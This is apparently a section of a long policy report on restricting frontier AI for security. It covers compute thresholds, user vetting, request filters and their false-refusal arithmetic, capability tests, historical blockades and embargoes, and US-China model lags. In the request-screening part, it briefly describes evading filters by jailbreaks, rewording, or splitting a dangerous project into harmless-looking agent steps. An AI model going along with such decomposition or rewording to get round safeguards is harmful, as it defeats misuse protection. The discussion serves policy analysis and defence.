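Biology is a harder case for the defenders. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that specialised models had helped to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. The newspaper adds that a relatively light model can design such viruses or toxins if it is trained further on good genetic data. A government can set a lower threshold for biological models, as President Biden's 2023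 executive order on AI did, but a lower threshold also covers more university laboratories.

Thresholds also restrict large models that endanger nobody, such as one a company trains to translate technical manuals. Big companies can afford the reporting and secure facilities the rules require, but Gupta and Reddie point out that small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't.

### The identity of the user

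Checking the identity of buyers and users catches a known weapons laboratory, whatever purpose it states. It works less well where private companies and the armed forces share staff and projects, because it is then hard to infer the final use from the customer's name. It also misses front companies, stolen accounts and people with good credentials who intend harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that the last group is a real concern, though suspicion of misuse is not proof.

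Nationality is an especially crude test. Anthropic couldn't apply it in June 2026, so the government's order cut off Americans too.

Vetting individuals is more precise but slower. In September 2026, Anthropic described two programmes, one for cyber security and one for the life sciences, that let vetted professionals use models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, and that its most permissive model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. A snakebite laboratory in Kenya would have to wait for access to that model, even if its staff could pass any background check.

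### The content of the request

A developer that hosts its model can also screen each user's requests. Screening catches openly dangerous requests from anyone, including vetted users, though users can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak. It doesn't cover open-weight models running on other people's machines.

People can also divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an AI agent that retrieves a paper, compares a genetic sequence and writes a script. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they may amount to a dangerous plan, so the article recommends monitoring the whole series of steps.

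That means keeping records, which customers with trade secrets or patients' data dislike. Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses that stores the records on the customer's cloud service. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects confidentiality, but it protects less against misuse if the people misusing the model also control the review.

Most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send ten million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary ones. Each day it would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. The table shows the results for filters that wrongly block fewer ordinary requests but still catch 99% of the harmful ones.

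| Share of ordinary requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused each day | Harmful requests among those blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.15% | About 15,000 | About 1 in 150 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

For half of its refusals to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only one in every 100,000 ordinary requests. Human review would be expensive because, at two minutes per request, the company would need more than 400 reviewers working eight hours a day to check the requests blocked in the first row.

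The mistakes would also affect some fields more than others. If 200,000 of the ten million requests concerned biology, and all 100,000 mistaken refusals were among them, biologists would have half of their requests refused by mistake, while lawyers and accountants would have none.

The filter's value depends on what the 99 harmful requests it blocks could have led to. If one of them would have helped someone start a pandemic, 100,000 refusals a day might be acceptable, especially if a weaker model answers the refused requests instead. But an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, so a 99% catch rate is less safe than it sounds. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a developer can close the account long before the hundredth.

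### What filters have refused in practice

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user work towards a biological weapon. The company could not yet distinguish harmful biology requests from harmless ones precisely enough, and perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions in biology, chemistry and cyber security would go to an older model.

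In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were being diverted to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Dangerous and ordinary uses are hardest to separate in these fields. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses, so although outsiders can see how the change helped users, they can't tell how much it reduced security.

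The blocked work can be valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, a common first step towards a drug, and two outside organisations tested the results. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. On three targets, the designs bound about ten times more strongly than the best entries in public competitions. One of the three was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, though a competitor's design that attached to a different part of that protein did about as well. A filter that blocks molecular design would also block this work for a scientist looking for a treatment.

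In cyber security, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it expects to be harmless, so a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless tasks. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

With Fable 5.1, in September, the filters intervened about 60% less often per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool, partly because Anthropic decided to let the general public use the model to find software vulnerabilities. It still diverts requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to test a system's defences. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 after a report that someone could make it find vulnerabilities. The boundary therefore depends on judgement as well as technology, although Anthropic also had several more weeks to test its safeguards.

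Fable 5 also limited help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned of more mistaken refusals, according to Fortune (2026). A scientist who doesn't know that a filter has intervened may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best and draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

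Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which wants to look careful to governments and useful to customers. They show that a developer can greatly reduce mistaken refusals of everyday questions within months. They are much weaker evidence that it can do the same for professional virology, where a harmful request and a useful one may be worded identically.

### Measured capability

Officials could instead test what a model can do. They could then identify a small, specialised model that is dangerous but that a compute threshold would miss, and clear a large one that adds no danger. Gupta and Reddie propose continuously testing for dangerous abilities in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and military operations. Each test would specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware. If testers found that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department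 would have to update its thresholds.

A model's knowledge is different from its skill. An existing test called WMDP consists of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security, but a model can answer them correctly without being able to plan the work. A useful test would have to measure the work itself.

Such tests are difficult to design and easy to misread. Guerra says in the RAND interview that getting information from a model is one small step in an attack, since the attacker must also obtain materials, build the weapon and release it. Testing all these steps together is very hard. A model may also pass a test and become dangerous later, when someone retrains it or connects it to better tools. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the tests, and that companies with privileged access to testing would gain an advantage.

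Their definition of a weaponised system may also be too broad. It includes AI that gives one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", for example by optimising logistics. They mean to exclude routine commercial efficiency, but a delivery company's routing software could help an army too. Their test for a crop-monitoring model is better, because the model would count as weaponised only if someone could adapt it to military targets with little extra work.

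A capability test identifies dangerous models but doesn't separate their dangerous uses from ordinary ones. A model that can design a toxin may also be the one a drug company needs, so banning it would block the drug too. Such a test is more useful if officials use it to decide which models need safeguards, then rely on vetting and filters to decide who may do what. RAND's researchers would also keep checks outside the model, such as screening DNA orders.

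### Must commerce and science shape what a restriction covers?

Commerce and science have to influence what most restrictions on frontier AI cover, and they do so through evidence, administration and politics. This influence does not always conflict with putting security first.

The evidence matters because a restriction protects nobody if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Even an official who cares only about security therefore has to know what competitors sell and what scientists have published. Leaving items that buyers can get elsewhere out of the restrictions is compatible with the scope reading.

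Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else, but RAND found the open-weight models it tested quite comparable to frontier models. Both could be right if RAND compared them with frontier models other than Fable 5, or if the open models lag on the few tasks that matter most. A government needs tests on those tasks to know whether a filter on Fable 5 keeps any of these capabilities from malicious users.

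A government cannot escape this constraint through determination alone. It can try to change the situation, for example by persuading other suppliers to refuse the same buyers, but until they agree it has to plan around what they sell.

How controls are administered matters because lawful users have to be able to comply. Gallagher and colleagues observe that a larger civilian market makes it harder to write controls that don't slow innovation or encourage illicit sales. A rule that treats ordinary medical research as suspicious can also damage security, because the work may move to places with less oversight, as Homeland Security News Wire warns.

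A government can solve part of this problem by paying for faster vetting, more inspectors and better filters, and by giving companies time to build identity checks before an order takes effect. But every filter makes mistakes, so someone still has to choose how many ordinary requests to refuse for each harmful one, as Anthropic did when it set its safety margin. Security alone can't justify any answer except blocking everything. A government could avoid the choice by shutting a model down, but then all the ordinary users would lose access.

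The choice is much easier for tasks with hardly any ordinary use. Few people have a good reason to ask for a working attack on a hospital's network, so a developer can block such requests almost entirely on security grounds. Blocking virology requests in the same way would stop vaccine research.

Politics is the influence a more determined government could escape. Gupta and Reddie note that when the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it stressed the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but did not address the misuse the rule aimed to prevent. The administration later approved H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of a settled definition of weaponisation, which left officials free to move the thresholds without showing that any danger had changed.

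A definition would not have stopped a president who wanted the revenue, but it would have made the change harder to describe as a security decision. Nothing about the technology requires a government to take such payments or let companies negotiate the thresholds. It could refuse the money, publish the danger each threshold addresses, and rely on independent testers, though the testers would need the companies' cooperation, or a law requiring it, to examine unpublished models.

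## What blockades and embargoes teach about keeping restrictions limited

Armies eat bread, wear cotton and travel by rail, so a government that wants only to weaken an enemy's army can find a reason to cut off almost anything. A government that restricts AI purely for security may have the same trouble knowing where to stop. Governments faced this problem in naval blockades and in the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc.

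### Contraband before the First World War

In wartime, a navy could stop neutral merchant ships and seize contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight. Ten naval powers, including Britain, Germany and the United States, tried to agree on which goods counted as contraband. Their *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually called the Declaration of London, divided goods into three classes.

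| Class | Examples | When a navy could seize the goods as contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Weapons, military explosives, armour plate | If they were going to enemy territory or forces, even through a neutral port |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, clothing, railway equipment | If they were going to the enemy's armed forces or government, and usually only if the ship would not unload them in a neutral port |
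| Free goods | Raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, farm machinery | Never |

Conditional contraband covered what would now be called dual-use goods, and whether a navy could seize them depended on who would use them. Flour for a civilian bakery in Germany was safe from seizure. A navy could seize the same flour if the buyer was a contractor well known for supplying the German army, unless the owner showed that the army would not get it. Without such evidence linking the cargo to the enemy's forces, the navy had to presume it was innocent. BIS's 2026 rule on rented computing reverses that presumption for data centres that refuse to say who their customers are.

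A government could add dual-use goods to the conditional list and purely military goods to the absolute list by notifying the other governments, but it could not declare anything on the free list contraband.

Many of the free goods had obvious military value. Cotton goes into explosives, rubber into tyres and ores into guns. The Spectator (1909) called the agreement a compromise, but welcomed the inclusion of nearly all the raw materials of the great British industries. British mills would need those cargoes whoever was at war. The free list therefore fails the scope reading of "security alone", because commerce helped decide what a navy could seize.

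### How Britain widened its lists

No state ratified the Declaration. When war broke out in 1914, Britain and France announced that they would follow its rules with some changes. According to *Nelson's history of the war*, written during the conflict, their orders of August and October 1914 rejected the Declaration's lists of contraband and free goods. The orders also extended the doctrine of continuous voyage, under which a navy judges a cargo by its final destination, to conditional contraband. The navy could now seize fuel bound for Rotterdam if, for example, the ship's papers did not name the recipient.

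Britain had a sound security reason for this second change. Germany could import through Dutch and Scandinavian ports, much as Chinese companies later rented American chips in Malaysia. But closing such a gap means checking neutral countries' trade as well as the enemy's, and neutral merchants then have to prove that their ordinary business isn't supplying the enemy.

According to *Prize law during the world war*, a study of the courts that ruled on naval seizures, governments kept expanding their contraband lists to include many of the free goods, and Britain went furthest in abandoning the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband. Britain merged the two lists in April 1916. It reasoned that so many Germans were now helping the war effort, directly or indirectly, that nobody could usefully separate the army from the civilian population.

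This was a reasonable description of the facts, given how both sides were fighting, but it removed the only test that had protected civilian trade. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, finds that attempts to control contraband in both world wars ended in an embargo on almost all goods, because very few goods are irrelevant to a country's capacity for war.

Neutral traders slowed the spread of restrictions when their government was powerful enough. Germany had been a major customer for cotton from the American South. Britain needed American supplies and goodwill, so it left cotton off its contraband lists in 1914, although it knew that cotton was used in explosives. From March 1915 the British navy stopped German trade of nearly every kind, but Britain did not declare cotton contraband until that August, when it also arranged to buy enough of the crop to support the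 American price. The growers' influence had delayed the listing by about a year and won them some compensation. The Netherlands and Denmark had much less influence, and their importers had to promise not to resell to Germany. Once the United States joined the war in 1917, it helped to tighten the blockade, and no remaining neutral could do much to loosen it.

### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

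Western governments faced the same question in peacetime during the Cold War. In *Economic Containment*, a history of Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, Mastanduno (1993) distinguishes two policies that officials often confused. A strategic embargo denies a rival only goods that add directly to its military strength, while economic warfare denies it anything that strengthens its economy, because the economy supports the armed forces.

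Computer chips illustrate the difference between a strategic embargo and economic warfare. In 1982 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could make enough basic integrated circuits for its military but too few for its whole economy. A strategic embargo would have let Western companies sell it more of these circuits, since the military already had what it needed, but economic warfare would have barred the sales because they would have helped modernise Soviet industry. Even a strategic embargo would have covered the machines and know-how for making the circuits if Soviet engineers could have used them to make better circuits for new weapons.

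The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Førland treats economic warfare as a range of policies and notes that a government can use a strategic embargo as one of its tools. An embargo that begins with missile parts can expand, one item at a time, toward broader economic warfare. Officials recognized the difference at the time. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the American diplomat Troy Perkins wrote that Soviet-level controls and a ban on selling oil to China did not amount to "all-out American economic warfare", according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. By December, the United States had gone much further than those measures.

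Both policies also differ from sanctions that try to change a government's behaviour. Harrison's *Key issues in economic warfare* describes economic warfare as unconditional, because it weakens the adversary whatever the adversary does. A government can lift a conditional sanction when the target complies, but an unconditional embargo has no such end point and can last as long as the rivalry.

American officials present the chip controls as a strategic embargo. Refusing to supply a weapons laboratory clearly fits that description. Refusing to sell to anyone in China fits it only if chips would otherwise pass easily from shops and hospitals to the armed forces. The goal of keeping as large a lead as possible fits economic warfare better.

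### How CoCom's members shortened the list

CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls, met in secret and had to decide unanimously (Bown 2023). A single ally could therefore block an addition to the list of controlled goods, but the United States could also block removals, and shortening the list took years of bargaining.

A July 1954 telegram published by the U.S. Department of State describes a bargain that Britain and the United States had discussed, in which the allies would get a shorter embargo list in return for better enforcement of what remained on it. The members would add any newly agreed items by the time they removed others ("peel-off" in the telegram), and Britain would check individual transactions in the goods still under embargo.

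In an estimate from the 1950s, also published by the U.S. Department of State, American analysts expected that relaxing controls would lead the European Soviet bloc to import about half a billion dollars' worth more of the decontrolled goods each year. They thought the overall effect on the bloc's economy would probably be small, because these imports were minor compared with its own output and its factories had adapted to the controls. But they expected relaxation to improve the bloc's strategic position, so the estimate supported carefully removing particular controls more than opening trade generally.

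In 1958 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that it was too late to stop the Soviet Union becoming a powerful industrial state. He wanted to keep controls on items of clear military importance and drop anything like an economic blockade. Foreign businessmen complained that the embargo lost them markets without noticeably slowing Soviet industry. After five months of argument, CoCom cut its list again, from 181 items to 118, and lifted quantity limits on other goods, according to Time's *TRADE*. Time had reported beforehand that trucks, ships and nearly all raw materials were likely to come off the list.

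It is hard to say how much of this was motivated by commerce and how much by security. Lloyd made a security argument, that denying a country goods it can make for itself achieves little. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international relations, made a similar case in *The Strategic Trade Embargoes* (1958), citing the launch of Sputnik as evidence that the embargo had not held back Soviet technology. But the businessmen's complaints gave governments a reason to make the argument and to keep making it until the Americans gave way.

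The controls on China more clearly went beyond their military purpose. CoCom's members had applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union, which ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes as a punitive response to Chinese aggression in Korea. China could get many of the same goods from its Soviet ally, so the extra restrictions did little to weaken its military. Britain stopped applying the stricter list in 1957. Its trade with China stayed small afterwards, which suggests that merchants had overestimated what the restriction was costing them.

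### Why the list grew again

Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo. The paper gives several reasons why the embargo list did not stay narrow.

Officials changed their view of what they were controlling. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, argued that the danger lay more in knowledge of how to design and make things than in finished products. That made military sense, because a factory is worth more to a rival than one shipment. But the same knowledge serves civilian and military production, so officials lost the simplest way to tell the two apart. The report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology, an argument that could also justify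 restricting textbooks.

The US government also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct that had nothing to do with the goods, including the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress watched the list for signs of weakness, which encouraged officials to be cautious. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that were widely sold in shops.

Allied governments again limited the growth of restrictions, this time by openly defying them. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and otherwise a close ally, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts.

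However, commercial pressure can also keep a list from restricting goods that matter for security, as it did with CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that members could ask for exceptions, and that CoCom granted thousands a year in the 1970s. The United States used one to let an American company sell precision machines for grinding ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment.

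American allies have stronger commercial reasons to resist restrictions today than they did during the Cold War. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But those governments have no committee where they can veto an American rule, and the United States can apply its chip controls to almost any factory that uses American tools. Allies can hardly prevent a restriction, though they can delay it or enforce it half-heartedly.

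### What it costs a rival to do without

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his textbook *International Economics* (1958) that a list of restricted goods should depend on how much it would cost the rival to do without each import, whoever uses it. Whether soldiers use a good is a poor test, because even buttons would pass it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev joked that a button was a strategic good, since a soldier without buttons would have to hold up his trousers and could not fire his gun. But an army that can't import buttons will get them from a local factory at almost the same price.

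In the simplest case, the cost of a denial is:

cost to the rival = quantity denied × (cost of making it at home − import price)

The table compares two invented imports.

| Import | User | Quantity | Import price | Cost of making it at home | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | Army | 1,000,000 pairs | $50 | $52 | $2 million |
| Machine tools | Tractor factory | 100 | $1 million | $4 million | $300 million |

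On Schelling's test, the tractor factory's machine tools are far more strategic than the army's boots. The rival has to find the extra $300 million, and some of it may come out of the defence budget. Kierzkowski, writing on the economics of embargoes, counts the time a country needs to build a replacement industry as part of what makes an embargo painful.

People overestimate these harms because they forget how well economies adapt. Naked Capitalism's *Economic Warfare* summarises the work of the economist Mançur Olson, who studied why the loss of supposedly essential goods rarely crippled countries at war. Germany moved resources away from less important uses, and Britain, which depended heavily on imported food, survived the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. Planners who thought an economy would stop without ball bearings or oil had assumed that production always needs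 the same inputs.

The test gives officials who care only about security a reason to stop adding restrictions. They can drop any item that a rival can easily replace, even if the rival's army uses it every day. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight one worked this way, since a rival would have lost almost nothing by doing without them.

But the same test can also lengthen the list. A chip used only to recommend films qualifies if it is expensive to replace, because the rival might otherwise have used the money or engineers for its army. Used alone, the test therefore leads back to economic warfare. To keep an embargo strategic, officials also have to ask who would go without the chips. If the rival's government gives its armed forces first claim on scarce chips, a ban may leave hospitals short while the army gets all it needs.

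Countries that impose blockades or embargoes also have to count their own losses. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), Schelling discussed a colleague's doubt that a country should weigh its own costs against its enemy's. A dollar the enemy loses is not automatically worth a dollar to anyone else. The loss improves security only if the enemy can then do less harm, or decides to do less.

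### Japan in 1941

A restriction can also make war more likely. In 1941 Japan imported roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then released none of them to pay for oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. The Japanese navy had enough oil for perhaps two years, and its stocks were shrinking daily. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

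In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the American political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects to go on buying. If its leaders expect to be cut off, they may decide to fight before the country grows weaker. On this theory, a modest restriction can be dangerous if the rival takes it as the first of many.

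The historian Nicholas Mulder describes a longer version of the same process in *The Economic Weapon* (2022). After the First World War, the victors turned blockade into a threat that the League of Nations could use in peacetime. Mulder argues that this threat pushed Germany, Italy and Japan to make themselves blockade-proof, partly by conquering land with the resources they lacked.

Other historians give the oil embargo a smaller part. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and early in July 1941, before the embargo, its leaders resolved to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. American oil had also sustained the war in China, so continued sales would have harmed people too. Both readings can be true if Japan's leaders had already accepted the risk of war and the embargo gave them a deadline.

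Some historians also think that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, and that the officials who controlled the frozen money turned his order into a complete embargo. If so, the most dangerous restriction of the period went further than the president intended. Modern licensing rules give officials the same opportunity, since they can turn a case-by-case review into a ban by never approving anything.

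An army that loses its oil stops within months, while one that can't buy the newest AI chips can keep fighting with the weapons it has. Chip restrictions would still create the same dangerous deadline if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence will settle the balance of military power permanently. They would then have a reason to act before the American lead became decisive, and that reason would grow stronger the more successfully the United States held them back.

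Even a government with no sympathy for merchants can have reasons to allow some trade with an enemy. *Wartime Trade Theory*, a chapter in a book on why countries trade with their enemies, argues that governments allow such trade when the goods do not help the enemy win the current war, or when ending the trade would damage their own country's long-term security.

### Retaliation with rare earths

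A rival can also respond with restrictions of its own. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have described how the United States came to control chokepoints in world trade and finance, places where one country can cut off many others. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes their image of Washington as a spider at the centre of a web. China controls chokepoints too. It supplies most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors, fighter jets and guided missiles.

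In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance on the use of Ascend chips made by China's Huawei. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China then stopped all rare earth exports, not only those to the United States. The Trump administration responded with is-informed letters restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics that, as CSIS points out, has no clear connection with national security. By August it had allowed sales of the software and of Nvidia's H20 chip again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals.

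China was also responding to American tariffs, so the chip guidance explains only part of the episode. Still, both governments ended up restricting goods because the other side needed them, whether or not the goods were dangerous. The United States also gave up part of its original security aim, since it had restricted the H20 on security grounds that April.

Even an official who ignores commerce has a reason for restraint, because other countries can retaliate by withholding magnets, and a shortage can hold up the production of American weapons. According to Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026), Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations wants governments to use chokepoints with discipline, since overusing them could erode the foundations of American power. Each use encourages other countries to find new suppliers. But a government that gives way to every threat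 invites more of them, so retaliation can't be a reason to drop a control that stops a serious danger.

### How AI strategists use these ideas

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to build an AI policy on Cold War precedents. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and competitiveness at home.

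Their theory of deterrence starts from the danger of provocation. If one country raced to build a superintelligence that would give it a monopoly of power, its rivals would have to fear either domination or an AI that nobody controlled. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of responses:

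- spying on the project;
- covertly spoiling its training runs;
- openly attacking its data centres or their power plants by computer;
- bombing them;
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think that fear of these responses already discourages a bid for monopoly. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they recommend that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals leave ordinary AI services alone.

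Unlike Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, this puts a limit on restrictions against a rival state. If a very large lead provokes an attack, a government that cares only about security should not want such a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject protecting model weights from the most capable foreign governments. They argue that it would take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They propose protecting the weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders instead.

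*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes much stricter controls against terrorists and small hostile states, with governments treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and the chips themselves could confirm which country they were in. Companies with a good record could move chips without a licence if they reported every transfer. Few ordinary buyers would lose access, but all would have to account for their hardware.

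The limits become less clear in practice. The paper illustrates smuggling with a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China, but its theory calls for deterring superpowers like China rather than disarming them. A tracking system built to stop terrorists could equally well enforce a ban on a whole country. In its discussion of competitiveness, the paper also counts domestic chip factories, economic strength and even political stability as parts of national security, so a government could defend nearly any industrial policy on those grounds.

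The comparison with nuclear deterrence has other weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to judge from outside whether a rival's training run is dangerous and then strike first. The government may be wrong, and the rival can rebuild the data centre or hide the next one. Inspections would help, but the paper suggests keeping secrets safe by having AI systems do the inspecting, a method it acknowledges is speculative.

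The comparison with uranium faces Helen Toner's objection that the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The controls would therefore reach ordinary users without anyone deciding to extend them. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that more computing still makes models more capable, and that delaying terrorists has considerable value even if it doesn't stop them permanently.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows a more conditional model. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Any country could end the restriction on itself by accepting the safeguards, which is a firmer limit than CoCom had. Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear dual-use goods, because many steps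 in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each good on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He says the case for his proposal would be much weaker, though, if better training methods reduced the need for huge clusters.

### How far the comparison holds

A blockade is an act of war, so its legal limits came from the law of war. The *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* required a government to announce when a blockade began and which stretch of coast it covered. The government also had to treat ships of all nations alike, leave neutral ports open, and keep enough warships in place to enforce the blockade. This last rule made long blockades expensive to maintain. A captain who seized a cargo generally had to bring the ship into port so that a court could decide whether the seizure was lawful. If he sank the ship unnecessarily, the owners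 were due compensation.

Export controls have few of these limits. A government can impose them in peacetime without enough inspectors to enforce them, and the cost falls mostly on sellers and buyers. Congress gave the 2018 export control law no expiry date, and American judges can rarely review a licensing decision. A Dutch merchant in 1915 could at least argue before a prize court that his cargo was harmless, and *Prize law during the world war* finds that even British courts sometimes still considered the old distinction between the two kinds of contraband. But export controls don't starve or drown anyone, so they need such strict limits less.

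Computing power and model weights also behave differently from cargo. A naval officer had to find out only once who would receive a shipment of coal, but a data centre's customers can change every hour, which makes a test based on the user much harder to apply. Weights are even harder to control, because a navy that captured a cargo had taken it from the enemy, while a government that recovers stolen weights may have recovered one copy of many. Although both facts tempt officials to restrict everyone in advance, a company that rents out computing can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous, whereas no navy could take back grain that the enemy had already eaten. This is a reason to begin with narrower restrictions on rented computing and hosted models than a blockade would need.

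In their shorter essay, *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) suggest that every expansion of the chip controls beyond the true chokepoints should have to meet a high burden of proof and carry an expiry or review date. A rivalry between great powers may never end the way a war does, and a set date would partly make up for that. Officials would still need a reason to let a control lapse. Even after the armistice of November 1918, Britain and its allies kept up their blockade of Germany for eight months to make sure that it signed the peace treaty.

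## What denial has achieved so far, and what it has cost

Susan Strange took Sputnik as evidence that the Western embargo had not held back Soviet technology. Critics of the American chip controls now cite Chinese AI models to make a similar argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls "a cautionary tale" because, by their account, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions.

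Even if the gap did narrow, that would not show that the controls failed. What matters is how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them:

months gained by the controls = lag with the controls − lag without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers were 18 months behind American ones in 2022 and are 7 months behind now. If they would be 2 months behind without the controls, the controls have added 5 months to the US lead. If they would be 7 months behind anyway, the controls have not changed the lead. If the controls pushed them to work more efficiently, and they would otherwise be 10 months behind, the controls have shortened the lead by 3 months.

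Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI developers would lag without the controls, so the evidence must be indirect. If the controls are working, these developers should have less computing power than they want and can pay for, and Chinese factories should be unable to make up the difference. Developers should also complain of shortages or delay their models. Such signs would show that the controls limit computing power, but not how many months they delay Chinese progress.

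### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. The comparison is imprecise because Alibaba offers some Qwen models only as a hosted service and OpenAI has also released open-weight models.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months, up slightly from three months between 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. To measure the lag on each day, it counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

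This test is easy for open models to pass. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results to allow for chance, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 would fail the stricter test against Gemini 3 Pro, but the margins of error overlap so much that it could pass the looser one.

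The open models trailed by 8 points on average, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a gap of "four months" can equal eight months of progress at a leading American company. Epoch also warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

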